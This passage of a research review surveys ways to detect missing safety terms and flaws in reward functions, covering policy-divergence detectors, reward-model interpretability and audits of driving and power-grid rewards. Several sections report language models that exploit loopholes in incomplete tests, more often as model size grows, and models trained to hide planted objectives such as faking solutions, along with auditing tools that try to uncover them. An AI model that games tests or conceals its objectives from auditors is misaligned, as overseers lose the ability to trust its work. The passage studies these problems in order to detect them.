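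Pan and colleagues wrote the nine flawed objectives themselves, so their results do not count as discoveries of omissions. But inspecting the agents revealed one fault they had not planned. In the Atari game, they rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and some agents used a simulator bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

### Detecting the change automatically

Pan and colleagues also proposed a way to catch such changes without knowing the true reward. Someone first checks that a small or medium-sized model behaves acceptably. A detector then measures how much this trusted policy and a new one differ in the probabilities they give to each action, in the situations that the new policy reaches. It summarises the differences over the run as an average or a range, and a large difference counts as a warning.

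The table shows how often each detector gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of distance between probability distributions.

| Flaw in the objective | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic: wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
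| Merging traffic: speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic: speed in place of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck: wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic: political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one flaw. The epidemic flaw is the clearest omission in the set, and detectors' results on it ranged from worse than chance to very good. Some of this variation may be luck, because the test used six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which gives only 42 pairs.

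Even an accurate detector of this kind would show only that a policy differs from the trusted one. A better policy may differ as much as a harmful one, so someone has to look at the behaviour to tell which it is. If the trusted policy already presses too hard, the detector will not flag a new policy that does the same.

### Recent tests with language models

Recent experiments with language models support the claim that a weak agent can look safe under a flawed objective. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They checked the programs against a complete set. By the end of training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the loopholes in 8% of its answers, compared with 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 65%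 for a 14-billion-parameter model. All three had the same objective and training budget, so an evaluator who inspected only the smallest would have greatly underestimated the problem.

Stopping training early can mislead in the same way. The 14-billion-parameter model did not begin sustained cheating until about step 164. Beigi and colleagues got an earlier warning by asking the model questions. They showed it programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the task, and asked whether each program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. The model's ability to answer all three questions rose about 40 steps before the cheating did. Versions of the model that cheated less than 5% of the time but did well on these questions had an average cheating rate of 37% 20 steps later. The model had apparently learned how the tests could fail before it made much use of that knowledge.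 This method works only for models that can answer questions, which most robot controllers cannot do.

A short or simple trial could also miss cheating. In the games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often had to win and lose several times before they discovered a way to cheat. Once they had cheated, they almost always did so again. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), cheating rose sharply when a task involved a chain of five steps.

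Some evidence also points the other way. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents on visible and hidden tests. The gap between the two was smaller for stronger models, though it never disappeared. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but the stronger ones were more likely to have built software that worked. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against inferring a general effect of size from comparisons between models, since the models also differ in training, design and prompting.

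The results are compatible because the studies compared models in different situations. *SpecBench* compares finished models from different sources, and a more skilled model has less need for a shortcut when it can do the task properly. Beigi and colleagues trained models of different sizes directly on the same flawed objective, which is closer to checking an objective before release. But the flaws they studied were loopholes in software tests, not missing physical quantities. When an objective omits a quantity such as force, an agent that is better at the task still has no reason to limit that quantity.

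An evaluator should inspect the most capable agent that anyone plans to train on the objective, after its full training run, and inspect again when a stronger agent replaces it.

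## Experiments that interpret learned reward models

An evaluator has to train an agent before inspecting its best runs, and if those runs look bad, it may be unclear whether the reward or the training is at fault. Examining the reward itself avoids both problems, but a learned reward model is a neural network, often with billions of parameters, rather than a formula the evaluator can read. The evaluator therefore has to work out what the model responds to.

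In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made what they believed was the first attempt to apply neural network interpretability tools to learned reward functions. They expect objectives to stay fairly simple even as the behaviour that pursues them becomes more complicated. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city can predict where the drive will end without knowing which turns the friend will take.

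### Saliency, occlusion and edited inputs

Gradient saliency measures how much the reward would change if one input changed slightly:

saliency of xᵢ = |∂R/∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is a single input, such as the brightness of one pixel. Suppose the reward model for the scratching robot is R = 4x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ is the number of strokes on the itch and x₂ is the speed of the arm. The saliencies are 4 for strokes, 0.5 for speed and 0 for contact force. An omitted quantity therefore has a saliency of zero, but so does any quantity the model is right to ignore.

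Occlusion blurs one region of an image at a time and records how much the predicted reward changes. It suits large images, in which a single pixel means little. The evaluator can use both methods to form guesses about what the model is doing. To test one, the evaluator edits an input by hand to make a counterfactual input, which might never occur naturally.

Michaud and his co-authors used saliency maps and edited inputs to study a reward model for a small grid, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. They trained the reward model on an expert's runs and gave it the true reward for every step, which should be easier to learn from than people's noisy judgements.

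The model received two pictures for each step, one from before the step and one from after it. The true reward depends on both, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent now covers it. According to the saliency maps, the model used almost nothing but the second picture. An agent standing on the goal hides it from view, so Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model was checking whether a goal was visible, and gave a reward when it saw none. They edited the pictures to find out:

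| Edited step | Correct reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere in the grid | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | A large negative number |

The guess was right. The model had learned "no goal visible" instead of "goal reached", and the two are equivalent when the grid has exactly one goal.

### A flawed reward that did no harm

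Michaud and colleagues then trained policies in a grid with two goals, where the reward model's outputs were wrong at nearly every step. The policies did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The reward model output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still best. An evaluator who had seen only the edited pictures would probably have predicted a failure.

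The same flaw could be disastrous in another environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal from the grid when the agent touches it. The flawed model would reward the agent for seeking out that object, although the true reward is zero. This would be a loophole rather than an omission, because the objective does have a term for reaching the goal.

They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest. Occlusion showed that the reward model relied mostly on the score display. The displayed score changes as soon as the player earns a point, so the model only had to detect that some pixels had changed. In Breakout, another Atari game, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the model relied on the ball instead. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Seaquest model's output became much noisier, while the Breakout model's output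 stayed the same.

This looks like a clear verdict in favour of the Breakout model. The returns of policies trained on the two models don't support it:

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
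| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Some of these differences may be noise, but agents trained on the reward model that relied on the right features did no better than agents trained on the one that relied on the scoreboard. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the methods are conservative, flagging major faults along with many changes that don't matter. Saliency and occlusion treat every change in the output as equally important. For example, multiplying all rewards by 1,000 changes every output but not the best behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states is a small change that can alter what the agent does.

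### Potential-based shaping

Rescaling is not the only way to change a reward without changing the behaviour it favours. Potential-based shaping adds a term built from a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step, a is the action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the factor by which each later step counts for less. Over a whole run, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state is taken away again when it leaves. If the final state has a potential of zero, all that remains is the potential of the initial state s₀:

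G′(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀)

Every run from the same start therefore loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. For example, suppose the scratching robot earns 10 points for reaching the itch in two steps and 2 points for giving up at once. Let the potential be 4 at the start, 7 halfway and 0 at the end, with γ = 1.

| Run | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Start, halfway, itch | 0 + 10 = 10 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
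| Start, give up | 2 | −2 |

Both returns drop by 4. The shaped reward looks different because it gives credit for progress as well as arrival, but it leads to the same choice and the same result in the attribution test, which compares runs from the same initial state.

Reward shaping can make an objective appear to include a safety term that it lacks. Suppose a reward model subtracts 1 point for each newton by which the contact force rises and adds 1 point for each newton by which it falls. A robot that presses on a patient with 3,000 newtons and then lets go loses 3,000 points and gets them all back. The force term is pure shaping, with a potential equal to minus the force, so in practice the objective omits force. A saliency map will still show that the model responds strongly to force, and an evaluator may wrongly conclude that it penalises pressing on the patient.

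### Simplifying a reward before looking at it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use shaping to make rewards easier to read. Among all the rewards that differ from the learned one only by a potential, their program looks for the simplest. It needs no access to the network's internals, only the ability to ask for the reward of any step. It represents the potential as a table or a small neural network and adjusts it to minimise one of two costs:

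- the average size of the reward, which favours a reward that is zero almost everywhere
- the average change from one step to the next, which favours a smooth reward

Either cost can be low for a reward that people would find easy to understand, so Jenner and Gleave suggest showing the user both results.

One experiment used a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal, then added different kinds of shaping, including a random potential that made the plot of the reward unreadable. The program recovered a reward close to the original each time. It should also expose the fake force penalty described above, because the right potential cancels that term completely.

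Rewards learned by a network were much harder to clean up. After preprocessing, the grid rewards learned from preferences were still very noisy, although the goal stood out a little more. Those learned from an expert's demonstrations were further from the true reward, and no potential could remove the difference. In a simulation of an underpowered car on a hill, preprocessing made learned rewards noticeably simpler but left some noise. In the same simulation, the program had fully cleaned up simple shaped versions of the true reward, so Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise reflects real errors in what the network learned.

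They judged the results from heat maps and graphs and did not test whether readers could spot a fault. They also warn that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from. Two rewards with the same best policy may therefore produce different agents in practice, so the simplified reward may be a poor predictor of how an agent trained on the original will behave.

### Pairs of runs as explanations

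Editing inputs by hand takes time and can produce situations that could never arise. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) automates the process. The program takes part of an agent's run, generates an alternative from the same state, and shows the user both, each with its average reward per step. If a car that drives straight gets +4 and one that swerves gets +2, the user can guess that the model penalises swerving.

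The program scores each pair on six criteria. A pair scores higher if its rewards are very different, its behaviour is similar, it is unlike pairs already shown, and its runs are short. It also scores higher if the choice of action matters at the starting point and if a trained agent might produce the alternative. The program builds the alternative one action at a time, using a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the technique Lee and colleagues used to look for aircraft collisions.

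The test used a grid in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. A neural network took the place of a human reader of the explanations. It was trained on 800 pairs and then predicted the rewards of new runs. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the model's actual rewards, so they accounted for no more than about 36% of the variation. It predicted better after training on pairs from the tree search than on random pairs. Wehner and colleagues state that this does not show the explanations would help people.

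The stand-in reader also had a fixed list of 46 features, such as the time spent using an item or the average distance from an object. It could not have learned whether the reward depended on anything outside the list.

Pairs with very different rewards are a sensible choice for learning what affects a model's rewards, but finding an omission requires pairs with almost equal rewards, like the two routes that differed only in a bird's nest. A program can find such pairs easily, though deciding which of them matter requires a person or a measure of harm.

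### Scoring every possible answer

The reward models used to train chatbots take a prompt and a response and return one number. Developers usually train them on pairs of responses after a person has marked the better one in each pair. The standard rule for turning scores into predicted choices is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. A gap of 2 points means that the model expects people to choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time.

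*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten publicly available reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of text, and the models' vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The evaluator has to choose the question but doesn't need to suspect any particular answer beforehand. Scoring every answer is practical only when the answers are very short, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion two-token answers.

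Two reward models from the same developer scored words very differently. One ranked versions of "love" near the top and put slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other gave high scores to "freedom" and its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" and "blacks".

The researchers then compared the models' rankings with those from a website where people choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. "Black people" came about 200th of more than 7,000 items in the human ranking and about 6,600th in the models' average ranking. Christian and colleagues say the likely cause is that words for such groups appear disproportionately often in responses that raters rejected as harmful. Exhaustive search is well suited to finding unwanted penalties like this one because they push some answers to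 the bottom of the list.

A result more relevant to omissions is that the models distinguished among good answers better than among bad ones. Their rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.19 for the 100 items people liked most and 0.08 for the 100 they liked least. A reward model that can barely distinguish bad answers from terrible ones gives little protection against the terrible ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two correlations may come from asking raters which response is better and never which is worse.

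### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that translates another network's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable idea, such as "refuses the request".

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, applied one to two small reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 pairs of responses from safety datasets. The autoencoder had 16,384 features. For each feature i, they added up its activity over all preferred responses (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻), then calculated

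sᵢ = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that received the top rating.

One test of whether these features mattered was to use them to choose which training labels to reverse. Reversing 5% of the labels this way lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 71.8 without hurting its score on ordinary chat, while reversing a random 5% gave a safety score of 92.8. The features can also help repair data. Removing the 4% of pairs identified as least safe using the features raised the safety score to 94.2.

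The method can only pick out features that differ between preferred and rejected responses. If a type of harm is equally common in both, h⁺ equals h⁻ and the score is zero, so GPT-4o never rates that feature. Shi and colleagues looked for safety features in data that people had labelled for safety, so the features they found were ones the labels already reflected.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that an evaluator can trace each score to a small number of features. This makes the reward model more like a hand-written formula, though the evaluator still has to notice which safety quantities are missing.

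Researchers also use sparse autoencoders on language models that judge other models' answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* looks for what drives the judges' preferences without starting from a list of suspected biases. It reports that sparse autoencoders produced much more interpretable features than the other methods tested.

### What preference data cannot teach

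Some gaps arise before anyone trains the reward model. The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. If both responses in every pair have the same amount of a safety quantity, that quantity cancels out and the data contain no information about its weight, as with lava in Alice's training map. For example, a million comparisons between gentle scratches would give a reward model no information about how to score violent ones.

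*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding how the paired responses in a dataset differ. The paper calls these differences the dataset's measurable preferences. The method converts each response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one list in each pair from the other, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the results. A language model then describes in words each feature the autoencoder learned. These steps don't require knowing which response people preferred, so developers can do them before paying for labels.

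Two of the seven datasets in the study show how much the source of the responses matters. In both, participants were asked to start conversations about values. In one dataset, 21 language models produced the responses, which differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic. In the other, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed much more in content. If the responses in the first dataset rarely differ in values, a reward model can learn little from them about a choice between values.

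This method is the closest in this section to a direct search for omissions. A developer could compare its list of measurable preferences with a list of hazards to see which hazards have no match. But the program lists only what varies, so the list of hazards has to come from somewhere else. The list of preferences is also incomplete. Its features captured 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing and missed the differences that produced the rest.

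With the labels included, the method also shows what people rewarded. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were toxic. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 such comparisons. A reward model trained on the corrected data answered 46.2% of safety questions correctly, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original data and 25% for guessing. The original data contained a safety signal that favored unsafe responses, so this was not an omission.

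In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Most of the raters were on the political left or in the centre, and the examples suggest that they disliked these mentions for being irrelevant to the question. The missing quantity here is relevance. A reward model could instead learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions where it matters.

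Preferences can fail to convey safety even when people see the unsafe behaviour. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compared several kinds of feedback on imagined runs. Plain preferences taught an agent its task efficiently but had no obvious effect on how safely it behaved after training. Only one method stood out on safety after 40 minutes of feedback. The paper's explanation is that preferences give people no explicit way to express a safety requirement. A person who picks the better of two runs doesn't say whether they chose it for speed or safety.

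### What fills the gap

When an engineer leaves a term out of a hand-written reward, its weight is zero. A learned reward model may still give an omitted term some weight, because it usually starts as a language model that already has associations with almost everything. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed how much these associations persist after reward-model training.

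Researchers gave 54 questions about the best and worst things to ten reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings. It was already present in the original language models. In all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" as the greatest thing and Gemma towards "Love".

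If preference data contain nothing about a safety quantity, the reward model may still respond to it in a way inherited from its base model. Nobody chose this response. It could be protective, since the base model was trained on a lot of text about injuries and may already rate them as bad, but it could also be harmful. An evaluator who finds that a reward model penalises violence in a few test cases should therefore check whether the preference data support the penalty. If they don't, a reward model built on another base might not have it. Evaluators can test for this by training two different base models on the same preference data and looking for questions on which the resulting reward models disagree, though this would miss any omitted quantity that both treat the same way.

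### Blind audits with planted objectives

None of these experiments gives a detection rate, but blind audits do, because researchers plant the flaw. They train a language model to have a hidden goal or habit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to identify it. These audits test the trained model rather than its reward model, but they address the similar question of what training taught the model to pursue.

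Marks and colleagues ran an audit of this kind in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as a model that had a hidden objective of reward hacking and had learned to conceal it. Four human teams investigated the model with a range of auditing tools, and three identified the objective. One technique from the 2025 audit prompts the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information that it withholds when it answers as an assistant.

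The success of three out of four teams is encouraging, but with so few teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Human audits are also hard to repeat, since auditors who have learned the answer cannot take part again. Researchers therefore replaced the people with AI agents, first on the same model and then on larger collections of models.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It audited each target 16 times with each set of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses.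 An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up varied conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
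| Adjusting the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Allowing an auditor ten guesses is generous, because nine may be wrong even when one is right, and a developer would have to check them all. A stronger auditor might do better, though, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the difference between well-designed and basic tools may shrink as agents improve.

How the behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest kind of target and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on easy targets would have far too much confidence in it.

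Tools that look inside the network helped less than the best prompting tools, and on the targets with the stronger training against confession they were on average worse than no tool. This was partly because the agents had trouble interpreting the tools' output. For one target that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents didn't follow this clue. They asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. For another target, features about AI regulation led the agent to a hidden bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without them.

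### Planted goals and missing terms

These rates may not carry over to omissions, because a planted goal is something present in the model. It changes the model's answers, which sometimes disclose the goal outright, and it leaves traces inside the network. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour may leave unusually clear traces, so the rates may also be too high for behaviours that arise naturally.

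An omission leaves much less evidence to follow. A reward model that never learned about contact force may have no feature for force, and then no prompt can reveal one. An auditor can detect the gap only by thinking of force and varying it. In the audits, the auditor is also told that there is something to find, which a developer checking a new objective doesn't know.

Researchers could also measure how often auditors detect omissions by planting them in a different way. They could take a preference dataset, remove every pair in which the responses differ in one safety quantity, and train a reward model on the rest. Auditors would receive the model and a description of its task, and try to name the missing quantity. Researchers should train some models on the full dataset to count false alarms. They should also use several base models, because an association inherited from one base model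 could hide a gap that auditors would find with another.

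## Audits of hand-written reward functions

An auditor can read every term of a hand-written reward function and calculate the return of any run someone can describe, without training an agent or probing a neural network. Knox and colleagues did this for research on self-driving cars. They devised eight checks and applied them to 19 papers, including every paper on the subject they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They chose ten arbitrarily for closer study.

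| Check | Question for the auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Does the reward give hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same? | 13 of 19 papers gave hints; none of the 8 studied closely offered a guarantee |
| Preference orderings | Does the reward rank two runs as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference points | How likely must a crash be before staying parked scores higher? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
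| Learnable loopholes | Do trained policies repeat an unwanted behaviour because it pays? | No catastrophic cases; one racing car always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Does something that matters have no term? | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
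| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the problem? | 9 of 10 |

The 2023 journal version treats failing any of the first five checks as a fault in the reward, and failing any of the last three as a warning. In the 2021 preprint, Knox and colleagues had counted missing attributes as a warning.

The last check shows how hard it is for an outsider to repeat the audit. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, its time step, the conditions that end a run and the discount on later rewards. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the papers' authors.

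### Missing attributes

The auditors compared the formulas with a list of eight things that matter in driving: progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. They assumed for the analysis that the list was complete. Each of the ten reward functions lacked at least one item. Time, collisions and progress appeared most often.

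Knox and colleagues call this exercise highly subjective. For example, one reward penalises acceleration, which partly covers both fuel and passenger comfort, but it would not register a driver who brakes safely but frighteningly late. The ten formulas, which the paper gives in full, allow a more specific count of the safety quantities they leave out:

- **Collisions:** two rewards have no term. One is for a racing game and the other for a lane-changing task in which collisions seem to be impossible.
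- **Severity of a collision:** of the eight rewards that penalise collisions, five charge the same amount for every collision.
- **Distance from other vehicles:** nine rewards have no term.
- **Red lights:** eight rewards have no term.
- **Jerk:** none of the ten has a term.

The formulas omit these quantities, but the audit did not show that the omissions caused harm. Knox and colleagues trained no policies, and some of the omissions could not have mattered in the original task. For example, a car that cannot collide needs no collision penalty, but anyone who reused that reward in a more realistic simulator where cars can collide would need to add one.

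### Crashing compared with staying parked

To check preference orderings, an auditor picks two runs that almost everyone would rank the same way and calculates their returns. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards:

| Driving task | Penalty for a collision | Return: crash halfway | Return: stay parked |
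|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 |
| Town driving, reward published with the CARLA simulator | 0.00002 × damage | 501 | 0 |
| Town driving, learned partly by imitation | 100 for hitting a vehicle | 16,900 | 0 |
| Motorway driving with overtaking | 10 | 674 | 0 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 |
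| Town driving with a preset target speed | 1 | 599 | 25 |
| Racing game | None | 532,980 | 0 |

The paper prints −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, which matches the paper's later calculations. All the figures depend on assumptions, such as a route length of one kilometre, since the original paper gave none. Knox and colleagues expect the overall result to hold under other reasonable assumptions.

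In seven of the nine cases, the crash scores higher than staying parked. Six of those seven rewards include a collision penalty, but it is too small relative to the reward for speed or progress. In the CARLA reward, wrecking the car completely lowers the score by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress, and the penalty would have to be 25 million times larger for the crash to score lower than staying parked. The seventh reward, for a racing game, omits collisions altogether, though Knox and colleagues caution against judging a game by the standards of real roads.

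### How likely a crash must be before parking scores higher

A reward can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still favour reckless driving. In an example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50, which seems like a sensible order. If a drive ends in a crash with probability q, its expected return is

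10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q

The expected return is above zero whenever q is less than one in six. With a 10% risk of a crash, it is 4, so driving still scores higher than staying parked, although most people would not drive at that risk.

The reward has a term for crashes, so the fault is again the weight. A crash would have to return about −10 million for staying parked to score higher whenever the risk of a crash exceeds one in a million. If the designer had forgotten crashes, and a car that crashed halfway earned 5 points for its progress, driving would score higher than staying parked even when a crash was certain. But the CARLA reward, which has a tiny crash penalty, also scores driving higher when a crash is certain, so an auditor has to read the formula to tell an omission from a wrong weight.

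Knox and colleagues turned this calculation into a distance. If p is the share of successful trips at which driving and staying parked score equally, the car travels

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

for each collision. The 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash. In the example above, p is 5/6, so one-kilometre trips give 5.5 kilometres per collision.

Only two of the nine published rewards ranked the crash below staying parked, so only those two have a distance per collision at which driving and staying parked score equally. That distance is 0.11 kilometres for the intersection reward and 1.02 kilometres for the crowd reward. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel about 2,000 times as far as 1.02 kilometres per collision. The estimate counts only collisions reported to the police, so it overstates how far these drivers travel per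 collision, but probably not by a factor of 2,000.

One reason to keep collision penalties low during training is that a beginner crashes often and may learn never to move if the penalty is heavy. With 10 points for success and 0 for staying parked, a driver who crashes on half of all trips should stay parked once the crash penalty exceeds 10 points. For a driver who crashes once in 1,000 trips, the threshold is 9,990 points. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest setting the true penalty at a level suited to real roads, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it as the policy improves. Another solution is to start from a policy that already drives fairly well.

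### A second review of driving rewards

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They named nine papers whose rewards have no term for comfort and found that the rewards they examined consistently ignored fuel and other costs. None of the rewards adapted to the driving context, such as the weather or the region.

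Safety terms were common but often crude. Many rewards give the same penalty for any collision, whether the car scrapes something at low speed or hits a pedestrian at high speed. They don't penalize near misses unless the designer adds a separate term, as several did. Rewards can also penalize waiting too heavily. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind an obstacle, where the growing penalty for delay can exceed the penalty for driving into the obstacle. In the roundabout reward from the earlier audit, a stationary car loses 1 point a second, so it loses as much by waiting ten seconds as by colliding.

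The two reviews don't provide independent evidence, since at least seven papers appear in both. They also classify some of the same terms differently. Abouelazm and colleagues treat the roundabout reward's penalty on large steering angles as a measure of comfort, while Knox and colleagues treat it as a hint about how to drive. Abouelazm and colleagues also recommend a penalty that grows as a collision becomes more imminent. But Knox and colleagues class rewards for keeping a distance from other vehicles as hints, because they want a reward to measure outcomes and not ways of achieving them.

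This disagreement affects what counts as an omission. When a car cuts in without causing a collision, a reward that measures only collisions may look complete, but an auditor who counts the other driver's fright as an outcome will say that a term is missing.

Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks. They consider the checks hard to apply by hand because driving is so complex, and suggest that programs that generate dangerous traffic situations could be a first step towards automatic validation. But like most of the adversarial searches described earlier, these programs usually look only for accidents.

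### Rewards for power-grid control

Research on power grids seems to have no equivalent of the driving audit. The closest is *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, which collects reward functions from systems that reroute power by changing how a grid is connected. Most of the rewards measure how heavily the lines are loaded. One measures energy losses, which tend to rise when lines are overloaded, so it discourages overloading indirectly. As with driving, some authors did not document their reward.

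Rewards for other grid tasks include different quantities. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) are about keeping the grid's frequency steady. *Look-Ahead AC Optimal Power Flow* (2023) and *Real-time scheduling of renewable power systems through planning-based reinforcement learning* (2023) cover generation scheduling. *Gym-ANM* (2021) provides test environments for local distribution grids. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) trains agents to keep a grid running through extreme events, and *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) trains them to reroute power.

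The table shows which of four safety quantities appear among the reward terms that each paper describes:

| Reward | Line loading | Loss of one component | Voltage | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Gym-ANM* | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Yes, on key lines | No | No | Yes, through power imbalance |
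| *Look-Ahead AC Optimal Power Flow* | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Real-time scheduling of renewable power systems through planning-based reinforcement learning* | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* | Indirectly, through energy losses | No | No | No |
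| *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the eight rewards measure line loading directly, four measure voltage and two measure frequency. Only one measures what would happen after losing a component, although grid operators routinely plan for that. None of the eight covers all four quantities, but eight papers are too few to represent the whole field.

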